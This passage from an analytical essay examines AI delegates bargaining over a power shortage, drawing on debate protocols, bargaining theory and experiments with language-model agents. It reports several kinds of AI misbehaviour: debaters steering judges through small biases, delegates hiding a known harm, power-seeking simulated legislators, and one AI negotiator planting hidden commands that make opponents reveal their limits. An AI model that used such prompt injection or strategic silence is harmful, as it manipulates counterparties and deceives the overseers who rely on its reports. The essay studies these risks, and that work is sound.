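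As before, K measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors, and d is 150K. If the bias in each step, Δ, is below 1/(16d), A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the true probability that the argument leads to "yes". For K = 1, this limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

This bias is tiny, but its effect adds up. Over T rounds with bias Δ, the information that the record reveals about the hidden answer grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until there is nothing left to reveal. A slightly unfair coin works the same way. Its surplus of heads grows with the number of tosses, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number, so the bias eventually stands out. With a bias of 1/2,400, Δ² × T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. This figure is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves out a constant factor. The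 theorem also assumes that no step is nearly certain to come out one way.

The result measures how much the record reveals, not whether the judge notices what it reveals or forms a false belief. No panel would read millions of rounds. The theorem also doesn't cover debates in ordinary language, where a debater may have far more room to steer in far fewer rounds because it can choose its examples, their order and its wording.

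Holland and colleagues suggest letting B challenge A's average error over the last W rounds, as well as individual figures. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a steady bias doesn't. With this check, a debater whose bias is at least 1/(d√W) wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least three in five.

The judge then has to do more work. To catch even a bias of 1/(16d), which the original protocol allows, the window must cover 256 rounds. If the judge samples as many human answers in every round as the original protocol does for one disputed step, it needs about 5.1 billion answers for K = 1. Catching a bias half as large takes four times as many rounds. The check also detects only drift in one direction, so a debater might escape it by raising some figures and lowering others in a pattern.

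Researchers have also found, as Holland and colleagues note, that several AI agents working together can mislead people using only true statements.

### Which rules of procedure help

Length limits have the clearest support. Together with slower replies, they removed AI's advantage over elite debaters, and they stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge in the mathematics experiment. But Kenton and colleagues warn that a short reply may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. A panel could limit the length of the debate and let either side attach a longer document for an expert to check.

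The order of speaking also matters. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time because one of their earlier experiments had found that judges could favour whoever spoke second. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the mathematics experiment, a reply from the solver helped only when the judge was especially weak.

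Requiring debaters to cite their evidence isn't enough, because someone also has to check the citations. In the COVID-19 study, the single adviser also cited reference sources, yet people were slightly less accurate after hearing it. An ordinary program can compare a quotation with its source, which would catch the quotations the critic invented. It wouldn't catch an accurate quotation that leaves out the next sentence, so the opposing debater still has to look for omissions.

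Panels usually discuss a case before they vote, but the discussion may add little. Carro and colleagues formed groups from people who had seen a debate. In the groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate. When the researchers gave more weight to confident members, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8%. That is just short of the two thirds that the panel needs in the power shortage.

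Discussion was riskier among AI judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges with the right answer often switched to agree with the others. Seven judges using a mix of models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% when they didn't have to reach a consensus, but they also had different personas, so we can't tell which kind of variety helped.

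None of these studies compared trained judges with untrained ones. Knowledge may help, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But the two groups may differ in other ways, and AI was still more persuasive than humans in both. The results for AI judges suggest that training should give judges practice in checking a critic's claim before relying on it.

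Whether AI assistance helps human judges seems to depend on what the assistant does. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI systems, each arguing for one side, accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critiques sometimes described flaws that weren't there. In the power shortage, an assistant could give the panel something to check by pointing to a particular hospital record. If it argued for plan B instead, it would only add to the attempts to persuade the panel.

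## Whether the systems can reach agreements and keep them

The systems may agree too easily and collude, but they may also fail to agree when everyone would gain. In the power shortage without plan D, plan B is worth 6 to every delegate and a breakdown only 2. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines the same failure between states. War is costly, so under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might miss it. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal. He also considered prizes that can't be divided, but found this explanation less convincing because states can usually make payments to each other or link several issues.

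### Deals lost to private information

Suppose a hospital owns a block of reserve power that a factory wants to buy. Each knows what the power is worth to itself, but knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale would benefit both whenever the factory values the power more than the hospital does. But the hospital has a reason to overstate its value and the factory to understate its own.

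Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no bargaining procedure can avoid losing some of these sales. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller of a single indivisible object. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a range that overlaps with the other's. Both sides are risk-neutral, and money is worth the same to them whoever ends up with the object. Without a subsidy from outside, no procedure then has an equilibrium with both of these properties:

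- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and not when the seller does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its own value.

The difficulty is making honesty worthwhile for both sides. A factory with a high value could pretend to have a low one to get a better price, so the procedure must leave it at least as well off when it is honest as when it pretends. The same goes for the hospital. In the example, a procedure that made every worthwhile sale would have to give each side an average gain of at least 1/6, or 1/3 in total. But the sales create only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to pay the rest.

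In one simple procedure, both sides name a price at the same time. If the factory's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a hospital with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4, and a factory with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the hospital's value is 0.4 and the factory's is 0.6, the hospital asks for about 0.52 and the factory offers about 0.48, so they lose a sale worth 0.2. They trade only when the factory's value exceeds the hospital's by at least 1/4. This loses about 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the total gains, because the lost sales are the least valuable ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average in this case.

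The panel could instead fix the price at 0.5 and let either side refuse. Neither side would have any reason to lie, and the sales would still produce 75% of the possible gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median value is below the buyer's. So a crude procedure may be good enough, even though private information makes a perfect one impossible.

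There are also ways around the theorem. If the hospital's value can only be 1 or 4 and the factory's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption about money and finds that efficient trade is possible if private information doesn't affect the traders' preferences too strongly. It also lists earlier results in which the loss shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, or in which an uninformed third party makes up any shortfall. A panel with its own reserve of power might be able to act as that third party.

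In many forums the delegates have no money to trade with, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but they can still bluff about what they would accept. Fearon's example of Japan in 1904 shows why they might not solve this by disclosing everything. Russia underrated the Japanese army and had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength. If Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack. Likewise, a delegate with a good fallback may be unable to prove it has one without helping its rivals take it away.

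### When the balance of power shifts

Agreements can also fail when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose systems H and I have to divide 100 megawatts in each of two years. Either can end the talks for good, but each side then loses 20 megawatts, once, and the stronger side takes most of the power. H gets 70 megawatts each year if the talks end this year, but only 10 next year if they end then, because a new plant will have made I stronger.

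If H ends the talks now, it gets 140 − 20 = 120 megawatts over the two years, and system I gets 60 − 20 = 40. Both would prefer a 65 to 35 split each year, which would give them 130 and 70. But next year H would lose more from a breakdown than it could win, so system I could break its promise and take all of that year's power. H's total would then be at most the 100 megawatts available this year, which is less than 120, so it ends the talks now.

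This is a simplified version of Fearon's account of preventive war. The declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Better information wouldn't prevent the war, because both sides already agree about how their strength will change.

A concession can shift the balance of power. Wikisum, a site of political science notes, summarises Fearon as arguing that a state can't credibly promise to use the resources it gains only for peaceful purposes. Computing power may raise the same problem between AI systems, because a delegate that wins more of it could become a better negotiator. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations to states and argues that the problems they describe contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

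### Striking first and committing first

Fearon also describes two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. In his model, suppose attacking first instead of second raises one side's chance of winning from 40% to 70%. If the damage from fighting, added across both sides, is worth less than 30% of what is at stake, then under any peaceful split at least one side would gain by attacking first. He doubts that leaders often face a case this extreme. More often, the advantage of striking first leaves fewer workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

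A delegate can also gain by committing first. Suppose two delegates must divide 100 megawatts and get nothing if they fail to agree. If H binds itself to walk out unless it gets 90, its rival does best to accept 10. But the rival has the same incentive, and if both bind themselves to 90 before either learns of the other's commitment, both get nothing. Each therefore has a reason to commit early, before it knows enough to do so safely. Some researchers call this a commitment race.

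AI systems may be better than people at committing themselves to future actions. That would make their promises more credible, as with the programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, but it would also make their threats more credible. The panel could discourage threats to walk out by deciding without any delegate that leaves, but only if it can carry out its decision without that delegate's help.

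### Majorities that make themselves permanent

Participants in two MIRIx workshops on AI safety in Boston found a flaw in parliaments of values that they couldn't fix. Suppose such a parliament controls an AI system that is about to build a more powerful successor, and some delegates propose a successor that represents only them. The delegates it would represent all vote for it and the rest vote against it, so a temporary majority can shut out the minority for good. The participants called this the problem of ensemble stability.

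They tried several voting systems, but none reliably prevented it. They also considered a special rule for successors, but that would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes. For example, if members H and I couldn't remove G from the parliament, they might vote to hand all future decisions about electricity to a contractor that answered only to them.

The delegates could agree in advance never to support proposals that shut one of them out. Suppose H, I and G each have a third of the control and use proportional chances voting. If each pair is equally likely to exclude the third delegate, everyone's average share stays at one third, and the delegates lose the chance to trade with the one they exclude. All three should then welcome a ban. But if H expects to propose first, with I as its partner, their two votes give the proposal a two in three chance of passing. H gets half the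 control if it passes and keeps a third if it fails, so its average share rises to 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 44%, if nobody tries again after a failure. H may then refuse to sign because it expects a larger share without the ban.

A forum could avoid some of this by letting people, not delegates, decide who has a seat and who retrains the systems. Those people would still have to recognise a proposal that changes the membership but is presented as something else.

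### Agreements that work as bets

Delegates may also disagree about what will happen. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties with different beliefs and aims who build one machine to act for both. The motivating case is two nations that might otherwise race to build competing systems. The parties want a Pareto optimal policy, one that can't be made better for one party without making it worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs.

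In his example, Alice and Bob are waiting for a cake that a robot will divide. Half a cake is worth 20 to each, and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split gives them 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy even though neither cares about the colour.

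Critch proves that every Pareto optimal policy has this character. At each step, the machine must act as if the importance of party i's utility were

wᵢ × Pᵢ(what the machine has observed, given its actions)

where wᵢ is the party's starting weight and Pᵢ is the probability that the party's original beliefs gave to those observations. It must also use each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour. A second prediction that went the same way would make it 81 to one. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never change relative to each other.

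Bob now gets nothing, when an even split would have given him 20. If he can still take anything by leaving, he gains by breaking the agreement. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) says that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Its model doesn't establish that they will, because it leaves out any control the parties keep over the machine. The losers probably won't accept the result unless someone can enforce it, and they become more tempted to break the deal as their weight falls.

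A panel also has reason to refuse such a deal. Someone who thinks red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, which is worse for both than an even split. Alice and Bob expect to do better only because they disagree about the odds. If the delegates represent groups of people, a town could lose protection because its delegate made a bad forecast.

Settling disputes of fact before the bargaining starts would therefore help. Critch's theorem assumes that the parties already know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He notes that a complete method would also have to account for what each party could get without a deal, and stop the parties from misreporting their beliefs and aims. A Pareto-optimal policy isn't necessarily fair either, since a machine that served only Alice would also be Pareto optimal.

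### What could make a deal hold

Each of the main remedies depends on something that the delegates can't supply by promising.

| Remedy | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A third party holds a deposit, and a delegate that breaks the deal loses it | The deposit is worth more than breaking the deal, and the third party can tell who broke it |
| Outside enforcement | The panel or a court carries out the deal and punishes breaches | The enforcer can detect breaches and stays stronger than the delegates |
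| Inspectable commitments | Each delegate shows the others the program that will carry out its part | The others understand the program, and nobody can replace or bypass it |
| Safe Pareto improvements | The parties agree in advance to make the worst outcomes less harmful | The delegates bargain just as they would have done otherwise |

In the two-year example, system I would gain 65 megawatts by taking everything in the second year, so it would have to deposit something worth more than that. The panel could instead control the power lines and enforce the 65-to-35 split. This gives a forum an advantage over states, which have no authority above them to enforce their agreements. Outside enforcement also reduced collusion in the production experiment that Lee describes. But the panel's enforcement power is of little use if the new plant lets system I ignore the panel.

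Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for people who send delegates to negotiate for them. Suppose each side would lose 20 megawatts to blackouts if talks failed. The two sides could agree beforehand to replace the blackouts with a penalty of 5 megawatts each. If the delegates bargain exactly as before, neither side is worse off, and each loses 15 megawatts less whenever the talks fail. But the delegates might bargain differently, because a delegate might make threats more readily once carrying them out does less damage.

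### Sharing a resource

Experiments with language models help show how much depends on the rules and how much on the models. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a model share a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately chose how much to catch, then saw one another's catches and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons, unless fewer than 5 tons were left. If each agent took 10 tons a month, the lake refilled every time and each got 120 tons over a year. If they divided all the fish equally in the first month, each got only 20.

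Even a selfish agent would therefore want the fish to last. Yet across the lake and two similar tasks, most of the models tested never made the resource last a year. GPT-4o did so in 53.3% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. The rules were the same for all of them, so these differences came from the models. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models being unable to work out the long-term effects of each catch. These are old models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current systems would fail.

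Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four established agents, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33.3%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less, so norms can survive a selfish member without formal punishment, though not reliably.

The resource also lasted longer when the researchers prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version of this prompt that included the largest catch that would keep the stock from shrinking. The agents therefore had less to calculate, which may explain the improvement as much as moral reasoning does. A panel could help its delegates in the same way by publishing a shared forecast.

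Researchers have since studied how elected leaders, sanctions and reputation affect cooperation among language models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) draws on that work to study self-government in the same simulation.

### Negotiating a sale or a contract

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The AI systems then negotiated with one another about 120,000 times, over a chair's price, a lease and a job offer. All of them used GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions.

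Negotiators with warmer instructions reached agreements more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues, warmer negotiators also earned more points overall. But they got less from the deals they reached than colder negotiators did. Dominant negotiators got more from their deals but created less value for the two sides together. These are correlations, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

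The negotiator that claimed the most value for itself put hidden commands in its messages, which made its opponents reveal their bargaining positions. This overcame the problem of private information for only one side. Its opponents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The best all-round negotiator, which prepared its strategy step by step and had safeguards to keep it secret, reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. A forum would need similar safeguards against hidden commands, or a delegate might lose because its opponent tricked it into revealing its limits.

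Each pair met once, and the meeting ended with or without a deal. The competition therefore tested whether the negotiators could reach an agreement but not whether they would keep it.

### Legislators under different constitutions

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) varied the institutions while keeping the models the same. It simulated a society of 17 agents, including four legislators, a prime minister and ten citizens, over ten legislative sessions. The politicians and citizens ran on DeepSeek-R1 and had invented traumas, fears and hidden agendas. The agents faced a 40% budget shortfall and later a water shortage, along with rumours that a council member was diverting water to allies.

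A minimal charter set only basic, weakly enforced rules. A fuller charter told legislators and the executive to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. Some runs also had a mediator, played by GPT-4o, that summarised the arguments and proposed compromises. The power-preservation index in the table measures how much the agents' language suggested they were trying to entrench their own power.

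| Measure | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-preservation index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Change in citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Under the minimal charter, one legislator threatened to cut projects in her colleagues' districts unless they passed her bill. With the fuller charter and the mediator, the agents passed compromises, such as a temporary wealth tax with independent audits.

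The results suggest that rules can change what the same model does, but the index makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A program calculated the index by searching the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for signs of power-seeking, such as calls to suspend civil liberties. A legislator who pursued the same ends in politer language would have scored better. Because the charter added principles to the agents' prompts, it may have changed how they talked more than the ends they pursued.

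Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that the index can miss subtle manipulation and that they ran each arrangement only a few times. They report results for three of the eight combinations in their design. None of the three has a mediator without the fuller charter, so we can't tell how much the mediator would achieve alone. The legislators were only playing roles, and a system trained to protect industry might not give up that aim because a charter required it to.

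## Who is represented and who answers for the outcome

An agreement that every delegate keeps can still harm people who had no delegate. In the power shortage, H, I and G all back plan D, while the town beside the diesel plants has no say. Suppose the town gets a delegate, T, which values plans A, B and C at 7, plan D at 0 and a breakdown of the talks at 5. The other delegates still value a breakdown at 2, and all the delegates, including T, bargain under Nash's rule as before.

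| Plan | Gains of H, I, G and T over the fallback | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A: shut factories | 7, −1, 3, 2 | Ruled out: I falls below 2 |
| B: share the cuts | 4, 4, 4, 2 | 128 |
| C: cut homes at night | −1, 7, 3, 2 | Ruled out: H falls below 2 |
| D: run the diesel plants | 6, 6, 6, −5 | Ruled out: T falls below 5 |

The delegates now settle on plan B. If the plants are harmful, the panel gets 6 instead of 2, even though nobody has learned more about the plants and H, I and G are no more candid than before.

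The seat has this effect because a bargain needs everyone's consent. In a majority vote, D would still beat B by three to one. Under proportional chances voting, D would have a three-in-four chance of winning, and H, I and G would have no reason to compromise, because the lottery is worth 7.5 to each of them and plan B is worth only 6.

T's weight also matters, because the delegates can agree on lotteries. With equal weights, the formula picks B over any lottery. But if the town is small and T gets a tenth of the weight that each of the other delegates gets, the formula picks a lottery with a 21% chance of plan D. T would refuse any chance above 29%, so its veto still protects the town somewhat, but the deal is worth only 5.5 to T instead of 7.

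### Who hands out the seats

The delegates can't be trusted to decide who joins them. If H, I and G voted on whether to admit T, each would expect 8 without T and 6 with T, so all three would vote no.

A common principle in democratic theory is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that this is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who belongs to the group. The town is indifferent between plans A, B and C, so an official who drew up the list of delegates before anyone proposed plan D would have had no reason to include the town. A forum should therefore reopen the list whenever someone adds a plan.

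In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model reads a policy question, lists the relevant groups and gives each a persona with its own values, unless the user supplies them. They warn that later stages can't recover a voice missing from this list. Models may well miss some voices. In the 40 constitutional assemblies of Ricaud and Galushko, the AI characters didn't write provisions about people unless their instructions raised the subject. The choice of model also affected their emphasis. One model family devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression for AI agents, and another only 12%.

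Adding seats can prevent agreement if each seat carries a veto. If a data centre with its own generators valued a breakdown in talks at 7 and plan B at 6, its delegate would rule out plan B, and no plan would be left.

Weights are just as contentious. In a moral parliament they come from one person's credences, but a region has none. Weights based on population would leave the town with the 21% risk of plan D. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, which would give the town far more weight. But someone would then have to measure the stakes, and every delegate would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

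A court or national authority that covers both the region and the neighbouring town would be a better choice to allocate seats and weights than an elected regional government. The regional government answers to the region's voters, who may not include the town's residents. The court or national authority could publish the plans, let anyone who expects a plan to harm them claim a seat, and give reasons when it refuses.

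### Whether a delegate speaks for its principal

A seat helps the town only if T pursues the town's goals. A delegate's principal is the person or group it represents. Tech Policy Press' *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* calls "whom does it serve?" the essential question about any AI agent. A delegate could serve its developer or whoever pays for it instead of its principal. Under a demanding standard that Jarrett and colleagues proposed in 2025, a delegate represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome it would have reached with that person present.

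In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion in the user's name and rank the proposed group statements. The site picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs and can produce a winner even when majorities form a cycle. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

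Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but there are signs that the agents weren't expressing distinct views. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote by themselves began with the same four words. On a measure of similarity where 1 means identical in meaning, such opinions averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. That comparison includes only 33 opinions based on interviews, and users chose whether to be interviewed, so those who agreed may simply have had more unusual views. Longer notes about the user didn't make opinions more distinctive.

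Checking representation with another AI system may not be reliable either. To compare ways of producing a group statement, Low and colleagues had two AI judges decide whether each statement represented an agent's user better than a plain summary did. Both judges rated the site's own method highest, but they disagreed about a method that asked a model to be specific. One judge preferred that method's statements to the summary in 26% of clear cases, and the other did in 87%.

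A right to correct a delegate is therefore a weak check if people have to remember to use it. The town could instead require regular checks of a random sample of T's statements. If T misrepresented the residents in one statement in ten, a group of residents who checked 20 random statements would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. They would also have to agree on what counts as an error. Some residents might accept the smoke in exchange for lower bills, so T's utility of 0 for plan D is already a compromise among residents.

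### What people think of AI representatives

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI delegates with 746 people in the United States. Each person did three exercises on dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed the person and then took their place. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone.

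Average satisfaction out of 10 was 7.6 when people took part themselves, 6.9 when an agent represented them and 6.1 with the single system. They rated the process with agents about as fair as taking part themselves. Most agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, but this explained almost none of their preference for speaking for themselves. So they seem to value taking part for its own sake, and a more accurate agent might not satisfy them.

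Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people, to find out what gave an agent influence. They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one the agent's principal wanted. For example, someone who wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got an even split would score 80 out of 100, because a fifth of the money went elsewhere. Agents had more influence when their principals told them to write more, cooperate less or state their demands in numbers. Agents that spoke later and agents that ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence. Telling an agent to argue more logically made no significant difference.

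These results are a problem for fair representation. Each person has a reason to make their agent long-winded and stubborn, but if everyone does so, nobody gains and the discussion gets worse. A town that can afford only a weaker model would also lose influence. The organisers could require all agents to use the same model, but the agents would then share its errors. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but haven't tested this.

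The study has other limits. The people never deliberated with one another, the budgets had no real effect, and all participants came from one online survey platform. An earlier version used written policies, but the simulated people were so easily satisfied with them that every discussion ended as soon as the rules allowed. The researchers switched to budgets because in a budget one priority can gain only if another loses.

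### Reporting disagreement

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues designed KITA AI to report disagreement that remains at the end of a debate instead of forcing a consensus. Its agents make proposals, and each objection has to quote the argument it attacks. An unanswered objection stands. The system then reports what each surviving position would mean under several value systems, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

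In the power shortage, such a report might show the panel that H and I still disagree about factories and homes, and that a persona for the town objects to plan D. This could be the first time the panel hears of the harm. But the rule about unanswered objections favours a delegate that raises more objections than its rivals have time to answer, so a forum would need to limit the number of objections.

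Mayoral-Macau and colleagues made it possible to run the system on past policy debates, with web searches restricted to material from before each decision, but they report no results and no tests with people. They say its output isn't a consultation with the population and that experts must interpret it. A persona can raise an objection the town would raise, but it can't consent for the town. If T were only a persona, its agreement to plan B would show that a language model predicts the town would accept B. For T's consent to count, the residents would have to authorise T and be able to dismiss it.

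### The problem of many hands

Suppose a forum without T recommends plan D, the panel accepts, and the smoke makes people in the town ill. The developers of H, I and G can each say that their system answered every question the panel asked it. The official who chose the delegates followed the rules, and the panel relied on advice that nobody had contradicted. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980.

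*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) argues that AI agents make this worse, because responsibility fragments when several systems interact to produce an outcome. The argument has some merit. If H, I and G all vote for plan D, each developer can truthfully say that D would still have won by two to one if its own system had voted differently.

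But the excuse doesn't justify the systems' silence. Any one of the three could have prevented the harm by revealing it, so each developer has to explain why its own system didn't. The other systems' silence doesn't make a developer less to blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided. Thompson likewise argued that officials should answer personally for what they contributed.

Almeida and colleagues want people to define and record AI agents' objectives so that responsibility stays traceable. A system's actual objective may differ from the recorded one, so the record would also need to include tests of how the system behaves when it gains by staying silent. It would help to name, before the forum meets, the person who will answer for each choice.

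| Choice | Who answers | What they would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Who has a seat | The official who approved the list | Why the town had no delegate |
| How each delegate was trained | Its developer | Whether tests showed that it would hide a known harm |
| The decision rule and the fallback | The authority that set up the forum | Why three delegates could impose a risk on outsiders |
| The final decision | The panel | Why it accepted plan D without proof that the plants were harmless |

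### Groups as agents

The philosopher Christian List thinks a group itself can sometimes be responsible. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), he and Philip Pettit argue that some groups hold views that don't simply match those of their members. Suppose three members of the panel agree that the region should run the plants only if they are harmless and the shortage is severe.

| Panel member | Are the plants harmless? | Is the shortage severe? | Run the plants? |
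|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the panel's three members think the plants are harmless and a majority think the shortage is severe, yet a majority oppose running the plants. If the panel votes on the two reasons and follows the result, it runs the plants against the judgement of members 2 and 3, who can both say they were opposed. The decision belongs to the panel as a whole, so there is a case for holding the panel responsible as well as its members.

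In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026) in *Q&A*, List says that a group is an agent only if it represents its surroundings, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals. A company can meet these conditions, unlike a crowd in a square. List compares AI systems to companies because both can cause harm that nobody can trace to a particular person, which he calls a responsibility gap. The law partly fills this gap for companies by making the company itself pay compensation even if no employee is liable.

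A forum that only advises probably doesn't meet List's conditions, because its delegates pursue rival goals and only the panel acts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came closer to meeting them, since they pooled information and worked towards a shared aim.

An essay on AIhub objects that calling a system a moral agent when it merely works independently lets people deflect responsibility. In the power shortage, the developers and the panel could blame "the forum" for the smoke. The comparison with companies is also weakest on the most important point, because a court can take a company's assets but a forum has none. List raises this difficulty himself in the interview.

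Five years earlier, in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), List suggested that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone else has taken on liability for what they do. For a forum, an agreement about liability seems much more useful than a judgement about moral agency. If the developers and the regional government had to pay into a compensation fund before the first session, the town could recover its losses without proving which system was at fault. The government would also have a reason to check who was missing from the forum. Such a fund shouldn't replace personal responsibility, just as a company's liability doesn't excuse a manager who breaks the law.

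### Reasons, causes and the power to overrule

A transcript records the reasons the delegates gave, but these may not be what caused the decision. If the forum picks plan D, the recorded reason might be that D keeps the grid reliable. The actual cause might be that three systems never mentioned the smoke, an omission the transcript would not show. Anthis and colleagues found that agents that speak later get more of what they want, but no delegate will cite speaking order as a reason.

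Organisers can look for the causes of a recommendation more easily with AI delegates than with people, because they can rerun the same session with one thing changed. They could reverse the order of speakers, replace one delegate's model or add a delegate for the town. If the recommendation changes, the thing they altered mattered, even if the transcript shows no sign of it. They would need several runs of each version, because the systems' answers vary by chance.

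The panel may have full legal authority to overrule the forum but be unable to do so in practice. A transcript of 200,000 words takes more than 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and the factories may need power that evening. The panel also won't reject plan D if nobody has prepared another plan. If it accepts 200 recommendations in a row, they may all have been good, or the panel may be unable to tell which were bad. An auditor could find out by slipping in some recommendations with known flaws and counting how many the panel rejects.

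### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

Most high-risk systems were due to come under this duty in August 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that Parliament voted on 16 June, by 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, for a package that postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts that already have to meet EU safety rules.

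Even then, the duty may not cover a forum. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components used in running the electricity supply, but a forum that recommends how to share out power may not count as one.

On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI in EU institutions and democratic processes by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, the resolution states that AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. A forum that advises a panel would formally meet this standard, but would not meet it in practice if the panel approved everything. The resolution is not binding (TRT Haber, *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*).

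The law on compensation is also incomplete. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, but its revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If several firms are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. That would help the town with the problem of many hands, but the town would first have to show that at least one system was defective. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that, in the United States, legal scholars have also treated AI systems as products and the relevant law differs from state to state. It may be hard to call H defective if it did what its developer promised and the harm arose because I and G kept quiet too.

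### Legitimacy and accuracy

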